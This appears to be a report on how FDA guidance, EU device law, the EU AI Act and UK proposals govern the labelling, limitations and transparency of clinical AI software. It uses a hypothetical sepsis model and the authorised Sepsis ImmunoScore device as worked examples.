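The criteria are law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets them. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Under the FDA's interpretation, the hypothetical sepsis model is a device.

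| Criterion | How the invented sepsis model does |
|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably meets it, because it uses single readings. Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings would not |
| Uses medical information | Meets it |
| Supports the professional's judgement | Fails, because an alert for sepsis is a specific diagnostic output |
| Basis open to review | Fails, because nobody has time to review it in an emergency |

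The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician. Software that showed only the 12%, without an alert, would probably still be a device. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

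The January revision relaxed the rules for less urgent software. According to Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The guidance limits this to cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the FDA also moved most of its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. This move doesn't change the outcome for a sepsis alert, which fails both criteria.

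### Letting the clinician check the basis

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, as well as the inputs needed, how to obtain them and how good they need to be. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. A clinician should be able to judge whether the data represent local patients and whether any group is untested or has results that vary widely. These items make up most of a domain statement.

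The FDA also recommends that the output for each patient flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values for the clinician. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts. The software flags days with no step count and large swings between days, because either could affect the recommendation.

In another example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software reads the radiologist's report instead of the image, and the decision isn't urgent. But the FDA treats the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, how the cases were distributed across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables influenced each recommendation. With that information, the same algorithm could have fallen outside device regulation.

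This gives developers a good reason to write a domain statement, but the FDA does not review non-device software before sale, so it does not check that the statement is true. Hospitals therefore have more reason to test this software locally than to test an authorised device.

The guidance also asks developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. It says some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. It does not ask for an interval or any other measure of a prediction's uncertainty.

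### What the law requires of every device

A manufacturer may not sell a "misbranded" device. Under section 502 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, or lacks adequate directions for use or necessary warnings. Leaving out an important fact can make labelling misleading.

Section 801.5 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires directions that let a layperson use a device safely. For prescription devices, which include sepsis software, section 801.109 instead requires labelling that gives a licensed practitioner the information needed for safe use, including relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. Separate rules require a new device identifier for a new version, which helps a hospital match a label to the software it is running.

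These general rules apply to claims about training data, calibration and uncertainty, even though they don't mention those topics. For example, a label that described the invented model as "validated in adults aged 18 to 97" could arguably mislead, because the test included only eight people over 90 with sepsis. HTI-5, the rule that removed disclosure duties for certified record software, did not change device law.

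### Special controls for particular devices

The FDA puts moderate-risk devices in class II. For many types it sets special controls, binding requirements for every device of that type. Several classifications for imaging software require the labelling to cover situations in which the device "may fail or may not operate at its expected performance level". One is 21 CFR 892.2070, for software that helps clinicians find abnormalities in images, which lists poor image quality and certain subpopulations as examples.

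Sepsis software got its own class in April 2024, when the FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the company Prenosis. The order requires labelling to include "situations in which the device may not operate at an expected performance level". The labelling also has to:

- summarise the development and test data, with sites, sample sizes and demographics;
- name groups defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity for which performance may differ;
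- explain the inputs and outputs;
- warn against using the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

Other companies have to meet the same controls and submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), before they sell software of this type.

The order covers the user interface as well as the manual. The interface must present each output with the information needed to interpret it, including the data summary, the test results and the explanation of inputs and outputs. The items named for the interface do not include the list of situations in which the device may underperform. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a warning about chemotherapy may appear only in the manual, although a reader could reply that nobody can interpret the woman's 12% without it.

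The order also omits calibration. It requires tests of "monotonicity", meaning that a higher score must indicate a higher risk, but a badly calibrated model can pass them. The order lists overreliance as a risk to health but does not mention underreliance, so a manufacturer has less regulatory reason to measure how often its warnings make clinicians reject correct outputs.

Some requirements go further than most hospitals' own practice. The manufacturer has to analyse the effect of missing inputs, show that intended users can interpret the results correctly, and monitor performance after sale. It also needs a procedure for telling users how well the device currently performs. A buyer can ask to see that procedure and the latest figures.

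### What an authorised device discloses

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, shows how one manufacturer met these requirements. It gives the main limitations and refers readers to the labelling for the full list.

| Subject | What the summary states |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults for whom a doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture; not evaluated under 18 |
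| Settings | Not validated in specific inpatient settings such as intensive care or labour wards |
| Meaning of the score | A score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis |
| Use | One result per order; not for continuous monitoring, alerts or following treatment |

This is far more useful than "use your own judgement". A nurse who did not suspect sepsis could see at once that the device would not have caught the woman in the example, because it runs only after someone suspects sepsis. But each limitation about patients or settings describes a group in which nobody tested the device, rather than one in which it was tested and did worse.

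The device also handles missing data well. It uses 22 inputs, of which 12 are required. While a required result is outstanding, the screen shows which tests to order. If the result has not arrived after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result" instead of a score. The software estimates any of the other ten inputs that are missing and lists them on the result screen.

The warning about probability is necessary, as the test results show.

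| Category on the screen | Score | Patients | Had sepsis within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 87.2 or more | 33 | 23 (70%) |

Everyone in the top category scored at least 87, yet only 70% had sepsis (95% interval 51% to 84%). The "high" category is so wide that the same 37% figure applies to patients who score 31 and patients who score 87. On the sample screen, a large "92" appears beside the words "score for sepsis within 24 hours". Many readers will mistake the 92 for a percentage unless they open the link that explains it. Printing the category's observed sepsis rate next to the score would be clearer than a warning about what the score does not mean.

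The summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but its table of sites lists two of them, in Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan, as sources of tuning data. Those two hospitals provided 376 of the 746 test patients. Only Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which provided the other 370, was new to the developers. A buyer who wants to know how the device performs at an unfamiliar hospital should ask for the Boston results alone.

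About 27% of the test patients were immunocompromised, a group that would include many people on chemotherapy. The manufacturer gave the FDA separate results for the immunocompromised patients, but the summary's account of the clinical study leaves out the figures. A hospital with a cancer centre should ask for those figures too.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance for all AI-enabled devices. It covers what manufacturers should submit for review and what they should tell users.

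The draft guidance has progressed slowly. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit, and in July 2026 its website still marked the draft "Not for implementation". The guidance was still a draft in October, when the agency moved it to its top priorities for the coming 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even a final version would only be advice, but manufacturers have good reason to read it because it draws on the FDA's experience of reviewing such devices and indicates what reviewers are likely to ask.

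The draft recommends that labelling describe all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. It gives the example of a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and says users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis. A sentence in the manual is unlikely to inform them at that moment, so the example supports showing a warning alongside the diagnosis.

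**Uncertainty.** Under the draft, manufacturers should give a confidence interval for every performance estimate, and the labelling should report results by patient group, site and equipment. Manufacturers should also tell the FDA how uncertain the reference standard is, meaning the diagnosis they judged the model against. This matters for sepsis, since doctors often disagree about who has it. But the recommended labelling doesn't include the uncertainty of a single prediction. The closest item is an explanation of any extra measures or pictures that give context to an output, and it applies only if the manufacturer has chosen to show them.

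**User interface.** The draft treats the screen, alarms, training and labelling as one system, and advises manufacturers to provide information when and where users need it. If a hospital can change a model's alert threshold, users should be able to tell which threshold is in use. For the invented model, the screen could show "Alert threshold at this hospital: 15%". The labelling should also define ambiguous inputs such as "sex", because one hospital may record sex at birth and another what patients report.

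**Usability testing.** Information that users misunderstand or cannot find is a risk that the manufacturer should assess under ISO 14971. If a manufacturer relies on a label or an on-screen message to control a risk, usability tests can help show whether it works. The draft distinguishes knowledge tasks, such as understanding what a score means, from tasks that require the user to act. The experiments with clinicians suggest that a manufacturer should measure clinicians' decisions as well as their understanding.

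The draft includes a blank model card and a completed example. The card summarises the intended use, the intended users and the evidence that the device is safe and effective. Manufacturers don't have to use a model card, and they may adapt the format. A card does not replace any information that Part 801 or a special control requires, though it can be a convenient place to put that information.

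The draft is stricter than the ImmunoScore review on one point. It says that test data should generally come from sites that were not used for development, including tuning. By that standard, the use of two of ImmunoScore's three test hospitals would need an explanation.

### Changing the model and its label

A model that goes out of date needs correcting, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Act, which lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan describing future changes to the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA can require the plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

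The FDA's guidance on plans for changing AI-enabled devices, reissued in August 2025, is final but non-binding. It recommends that a plan describe each change, the method for making and testing it, and its benefits and risks. Manufacturers should tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should revise the labelling to explain what changed and how the device now performs.

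Suppose the invented model's maker wants to remove the warning about chemotherapy. Its plan might allow this once the maker has tested a retrained version on at least 100 sepsis cases in patients who had chemotherapy in the past 30 days, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the share of cases caught is at least 50%. If the new version caught 60 of 100 cases, the interval would be about 50% to 69%, which narrowly meets the requirement, so the maker could remove the warning. If it caught 55, the interval would start at about 45% and the warning would stay. A real plan would also need a limit on false alerts. Setting these numbers in advance stops the maker from lowering the standard after seeing the results.

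Plans can also allow different changes at different hospitals, such as a local correction of the log-odds. Each hospital then needs its own label, and the plan should specify who writes it.

### Generative AI

The FDA has no specific guidance yet on devices that use generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper creates no duties. Taylor reports that draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Settled advice, let alone binding advice, is therefore still some time away.

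Under existing law, the decision-support exclusion covers only software for health care professionals, so a chatbot that recommends treatment to patients does not qualify. A tool for doctors might qualify if it suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms and test results for the doctor to review. But the FDA says it will still oversee software if nobody can verify that the information behind its specific diagnostic recommendations comes from well-understood and accepted sources. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its answers draw on billions of pages of text.

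A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" does not by itself determine a product's intended use. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can infer intended use from the manufacturer's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing sepsis would have difficulty relying on a contrary disclaimer in small print.

The sepsis rules suggest a better approach, because they require a list of known weak points as well as a general caution. For a language model, the list would include the tasks and types of patients on which it did poorly in the developer's tests.

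### What a warning does to liability

If the woman on chemotherapy sues, her lawyers could claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a known gap, that the clinician fell below the standard of care, or both. State law governs most of these claims. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about drugs and devices.

Most states apply the learned intermediary doctrine to prescription products. Under it, the manufacturer owes its warning to the clinician, who then decides what to do and what to tell the patient. A clear warning about chemotherapy would help the manufacturer in a lawsuit and could count against a clinician who ignored it. General advice to "use clinical judgement" protects the manufacturer less, because it leaves out the danger that caused the harm.

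A warning does not always end the manufacturer's responsibility. For ordinary products, courts may expect a company to remove a danger through reasonable design, not just warn about it, although many states apply different rules to prescription devices. The woman's lawyers might ask why software that could read her medication record did not block the estimate.

In a failure-to-warn case, the patient usually has to show that a better warning would have changed what the clinician did. The manufacturer may therefore also have a defence if the clinician admits to never looking at the label, since a better label might have made no difference. That defence is less likely to help when the complaint is that the warning should have been on the screen.

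FDA authorisation protects some manufacturers from state-law claims more than others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many such claims about devices that have gone through premarket approval, the strictest route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims about a device cleared through a 510(k). Sepsis software normally takes the 510(k) route, so its manufacturer may well have to defend its label in court. The manufacturer could argue that the FDA's special controls are specific enough to block some claims.

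Disclosed error rates might also change how jurors see the clinician. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed in one story, read by 652 people, and cancer in the other, read by 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

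| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged radiologists most harshly for overruling a correct AI. They were more forgiving when they learned that half of the AI's positive results were false, probably because ignoring such a system seemed reasonable. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the abnormality, participants were also more forgiving if they learned that the AI rarely missed cases, perhaps because this made the case look unusually hard. Both effects were large for the brain bleed but smaller for cancer, where they could be due to chance.

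Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages won't carry over to a courtroom. The experiment also tested overall error rates, not a warning about one patient, and such a warning could count against a clinician who saw it and went ahead. Still, the experiment gives clinicians a self-interested reason to want honest labels. A doctor who dismissed an alert from the invented model could cite the label's figure that 76% of its alerts are false.

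That defence depends on records. For each prediction, the hospital should store the model's version, the output, any warning shown on screen and the label in force that day. Otherwise the woman's lawyers and the hospital's will have to argue about whether the nurse saw the message about chemotherapy.

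## Meeting the European and British rules

Two laws apply to an AI medical device in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers all medical devices and has applied since May 2021. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes any AI device that an independent assessor (a notified body) must check before sale. The invented sepsis model would need that check, because the device regulation's upper risk classes include software that informs decisions that could lead to death or serious harm. The high-risk duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

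### Risk control and instructions under the device regulation

Annex I of the device regulation lists the safety requirements. It ranks risk controls in the same order as ISO 14971, with safe design first and safety information last, but makes that order legally binding. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefits and risks.

A manufacturer that knew about the chemotherapy gap would therefore need a good reason to rely on a sentence in the manual instead of a block.

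The instructions for use must cover:

- the intended purpose, with the intended users, patient groups and contraindications;
- the device's performance;
- residual risks, meaning those that remain after the other controls;
- warnings, precautions and limitations of use.

For the invented model, recent chemotherapy would be a contraindication, and the lack of testing on wards would be a limitation. One residual risk is that 40% of patients with sepsis trigger no alert. Makers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of accuracy, but the annex doesn't say whether this means average accuracy or accuracy for one patient.

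The Commission recently began allowing electronic instructions for healthcare professionals, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). A link beside the model's score could therefore open the legally required instructions.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 13 of the AI Act is the closest European law comes to requiring a domain statement. The right-hand column shows what the invented model's maker might write.

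| What the instructions must cover | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, and how the developers measured it | AUROC 0.86; 24% of alerts right; 60% of sepsis cases caught |
| Foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy | A hospital with a different sepsis rate or different thermometers |
| Foreseeable circumstances that create risks, including misuse | Sending a patient home because no alert appeared |
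| Performance for specific groups | 64% of cases caught at ages 18 to 64, 58% at 65 to 90; too few cases over 90 to judge |
| Input specifications, or information about the data | Six inputs; almost no patients with recent chemotherapy |
| Help in interpreting the output | At the original hospitals, about 12 of 100 patients who scored 12% developed sepsis |

The last three items apply only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", and the Act doesn't define either phrase. The duty to report group performance also covers only groups on which the maker intends the system to be used.

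Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and disregard it. The manufacturer can build in measures for this or tell the hospital which ones to take. The article does not mention underreliance, the main problem in the dermatology study by Küper and colleagues.

Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate, to perform consistently throughout its life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions but may choose which measure to use. A manufacturer could therefore report only the AUROC, which would not reveal the miscalibration at the fourth hospital.

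Article 26 places duties on the "deployer", which here is the hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, it must suspend use of the system and report the problem.

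A sentence in the instructions can therefore legally oblige the hospital to do more work. If the instructions require buyers to compare a year of local predictions with outcomes, the hospital will need staff and data for the comparison. Hospitals should read the instructions before signing, because a manufacturer could use them to pass on work it ought to do itself. Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but they should keep them longer because a patient may sue years later.

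### Is written disclosure enough?

Both laws require written disclosure, but neither explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate for each patient or an automatic check for patients outside the model's applicability domain.

A lawyer could still argue that some devices need them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies and interpret the output correctly, and a nurse who sees only "12%" can do neither for the woman on chemotherapy. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions systems that safely interrupt their operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". The device regulation also ranks a block above a warning in its order of controls.

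However, recitals create no duties of their own, and the interruption appears in the recital only as an example. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk, so a manufacturer could argue that training and clear instructions are enough. It could also argue that an automatic check would do harm, because most flags are false and could lead clinicians to reject correct predictions.

The answer probably depends on the type of gap. The case for a block is strong for a known and easily recognised group, such as patients with recent chemotherapy. For unfamiliar patients in general, it depends on how well the detector works, and a manufacturer should test a detector and record the result even if it decides not to use the detector. The case for an uncertainty interval is weaker, since there is little evidence that intervals improve clinicians' decisions. European technical standards may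 settle some of these questions, but they are behind schedule.

### The joint guidance

In June 2025 two groups of national representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, endorsed guidance on how the two laws fit together, which the Commission announced as *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a high-risk device must comply with both laws, but the manufacturer can build the AI Act's duties into its existing device procedures, for example by keeping a single set of technical documents.

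GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices* notes that the guidance also distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from the device regulation's "user". The deployer of the sepsis model would normally be the hospital, while the user is the nurse. A manufacturer might satisfy Article 13 by sending a complete file to the hospital, even if the nurse never sees it. But the device regulation requires instructions the intended user can readily understand, so the nurse needs a version too.

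The MDCG (2025) states that the views in its guidance are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. The guidance predates the change in the AI Act's deadlines.

### The new dates

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to have standards and guidelines ready before companies had to comply. The amending law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It sets two new starting dates, which the European Parliament lists.

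| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives enough protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses on the AI Act's own list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The AI Act's own list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a company that marketed the sepsis model for triage should prepare for the 2027 date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* shows that the delay applies to the whole block of articles that contains both manufacturers' and hospitals' duties.

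Devices already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older model for years without receiving Article 13 instructions, unless it asks for them in the contract. The rule might also discourage manufacturers from retraining models that need it.

The Omnibus also reduces duplication. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), in its article on data and digital law, says that some AI Act requirements will not apply where device law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The duty to state the intended purpose is an obvious candidate for this exemption because both laws impose it. The AI Act's provision on automation bias probably would not qualify, since the device regulation addresses errors in use only in general terms.

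### The proposal to put device law first

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of the device regulation that would make device law the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still considering the proposal in mid-2026. Unless they adopt it, the AI Act as amended by the Omnibus applies to devices.

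The proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 do not apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements for manufacturers to device law, but hospitals' duties under Article 26 could disappear because the device regulation has no equivalent. The proposal would also lower the risk class of some software, and software that no longer needed a notified body would generally stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

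Supporters of simplification argue that manufacturers face overlapping rules, heavy paperwork, vague definitions and missing standards. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool reportedly used by 42% of US doctors, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company said it could not realistically meet the AI Act's obligations. But those obligations did not yet apply, so the case is better evidence of the effect of uncertainty about the rules than of the effect of the obligations.

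Some in the industry think the Omnibus did too little. It fully exempted machinery makers from direct application of the AI Act but gave device makers a narrower mechanism, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes. The trade association MedTech Europe also fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

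The European Parliament (2026) presents the Omnibus as a way to help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. The best argument for keeping them for devices is that device law does not specifically require manufacturers to provide results for patient groups or information about the training data. The earlier audits found that few manufacturers publish this information voluntarily. The EU could remove duplicate paperwork with little harm to patients, but buyers would have less information if it dropped these duties without replacing them.

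### Britain's current rules and proposals

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulation. The directives rank risk controls in the same order. But the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), notes in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) that the 2002 rules do not address transparency or explainability. They also do not specifically require a per-patient uncertainty estimate or an automatic domain check.

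Experts pointed out in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that nobody verifies the intended purpose of devices in the lowest risk class before sale. They suggested publishing each statement of purpose when the manufacturer registers the device. This would be cheap, and buyers could compare the official purpose with the sales brochure. Rules in force since 2025 require manufacturers to monitor devices more actively after sale but don't specify which changes in an AI system's behaviour matter.

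Wider reform is coming. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up, received 761 responses to a call for evidence. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are sufficient. People who want change are more likely to respond, so the figure probably overstates general dissatisfaction.

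The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, as the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports. They include plans that authorise changes to a model in advance, staged authorisation, and contracts that divide responsibilities clearly between manufacturers and healthcare providers. Manufacturers may also have to provide model cards and "dynamic labelling", according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

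None of this has changed the law yet, as Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out. A health bill would let ministers create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself, but the details would have to be set out in later regulations.

In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body welcomed planned MHRA guidance for manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people use a device in practice. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, criticised the Commission's report and was concerned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in software they do not control, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

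### What the Airlock trials found

In the AI Airlock, developers test products with the MHRA to find out where the rules fall short. One product in the pilot, OncoFlow, suggests cancer treatments to teams of specialists. In a survey of 16 clinicians, nine wanted detailed explanations of its uncertainty or limits, seven wanted it to flag uncertain outputs, and none wanted it to leave the uncertainty out.

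The clinicians also wanted more detail for high-risk and acute cases, although these often leave staff the least time to read. Participants in a workshop described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* suggested a compromise, a short summary with further detail on request. They said that too much information can reduce confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. They wanted clinicians to see the reasons for the individual output and which data were missing. Both exercises collected opinions, and neither tested whether explanations improved decisions.

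OncoFlow's design applies some of these ideas. If a report does not give the tumour's grade, the software writes "Not Reported" instead of guessing. The model could make confident suggestions about rare tumours without evidence, so the developers designed it to send uncertain outputs to a person rather than show them as recommendations.

Another product, SmartGuideline, answers medical questions using national guidelines. It produced no invented facts in 436 answers, while a baseline model produced 23. The true rate of invented facts could still be as high as about 0.7%. The MHRA also notes that reducing invented facts can increase omissions, which readers may find harder to notice.

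A third trial monitored how often staff agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays in Leeds and Glasgow. Agreement rose in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The four Glasgow readers were trainees who often worked at night, while three of the four in Leeds had over ten years' experience and all worked daytime hours. The pilot report's summary calls the rise in Glasgow over-reliance, but the detailed account says only that it may suggest automation bias. The analysis was interim, and a single reader could have caused the trend. Agreement also rises when readers learn to recognise correct advice, so a hospital needs to know how often readers agree with wrong outputs.

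The second phase tested TORTUS, which writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose, compared with 20% when safeguards were active. The cause of the fall is unclear, because the safeguard meant to keep the tool within its purpose had no significant effect in real use. A rate of 20% is still too high to rely on a disclaimer alone, and the MHRA calls disclaimers passive controls that do not stop a model from producing such content.

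TORTUS's accuracy could also make users less careful. Its precision was 98.9%, and workshop participants expected people to check less as their trust grew. If 11 of every 1,000 statements are wrong and doctors at first catch 90% of the errors, about one remains. If they later catch only half, five or six remain, although the software has not changed. The participants suggested tracking how long doctors spend reviewing notes and how much they edit them.

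### Principles shared across borders

Regulators have also agreed on non-binding international principles, which help manufacturers that sell in several countries. The transparency principles that the US, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2024 cover who needs information and why, what they need, and where, when and how to provide it. The information should include known limitations, such as biases and patient groups that are poorly represented in the data. The regulators also favour using the software's screen to present the information and testing it with its intended readers.

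In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Principle 9 calls for clear, essential information for users, including news of updates and a way to report concerns. Principle 10 calls for monitoring after release. Principle 7 asks developers to assess how well clinicians and the AI perform together. A buyer can cite it when asking for a test of whether the device's warnings improve clinicians' decisions.
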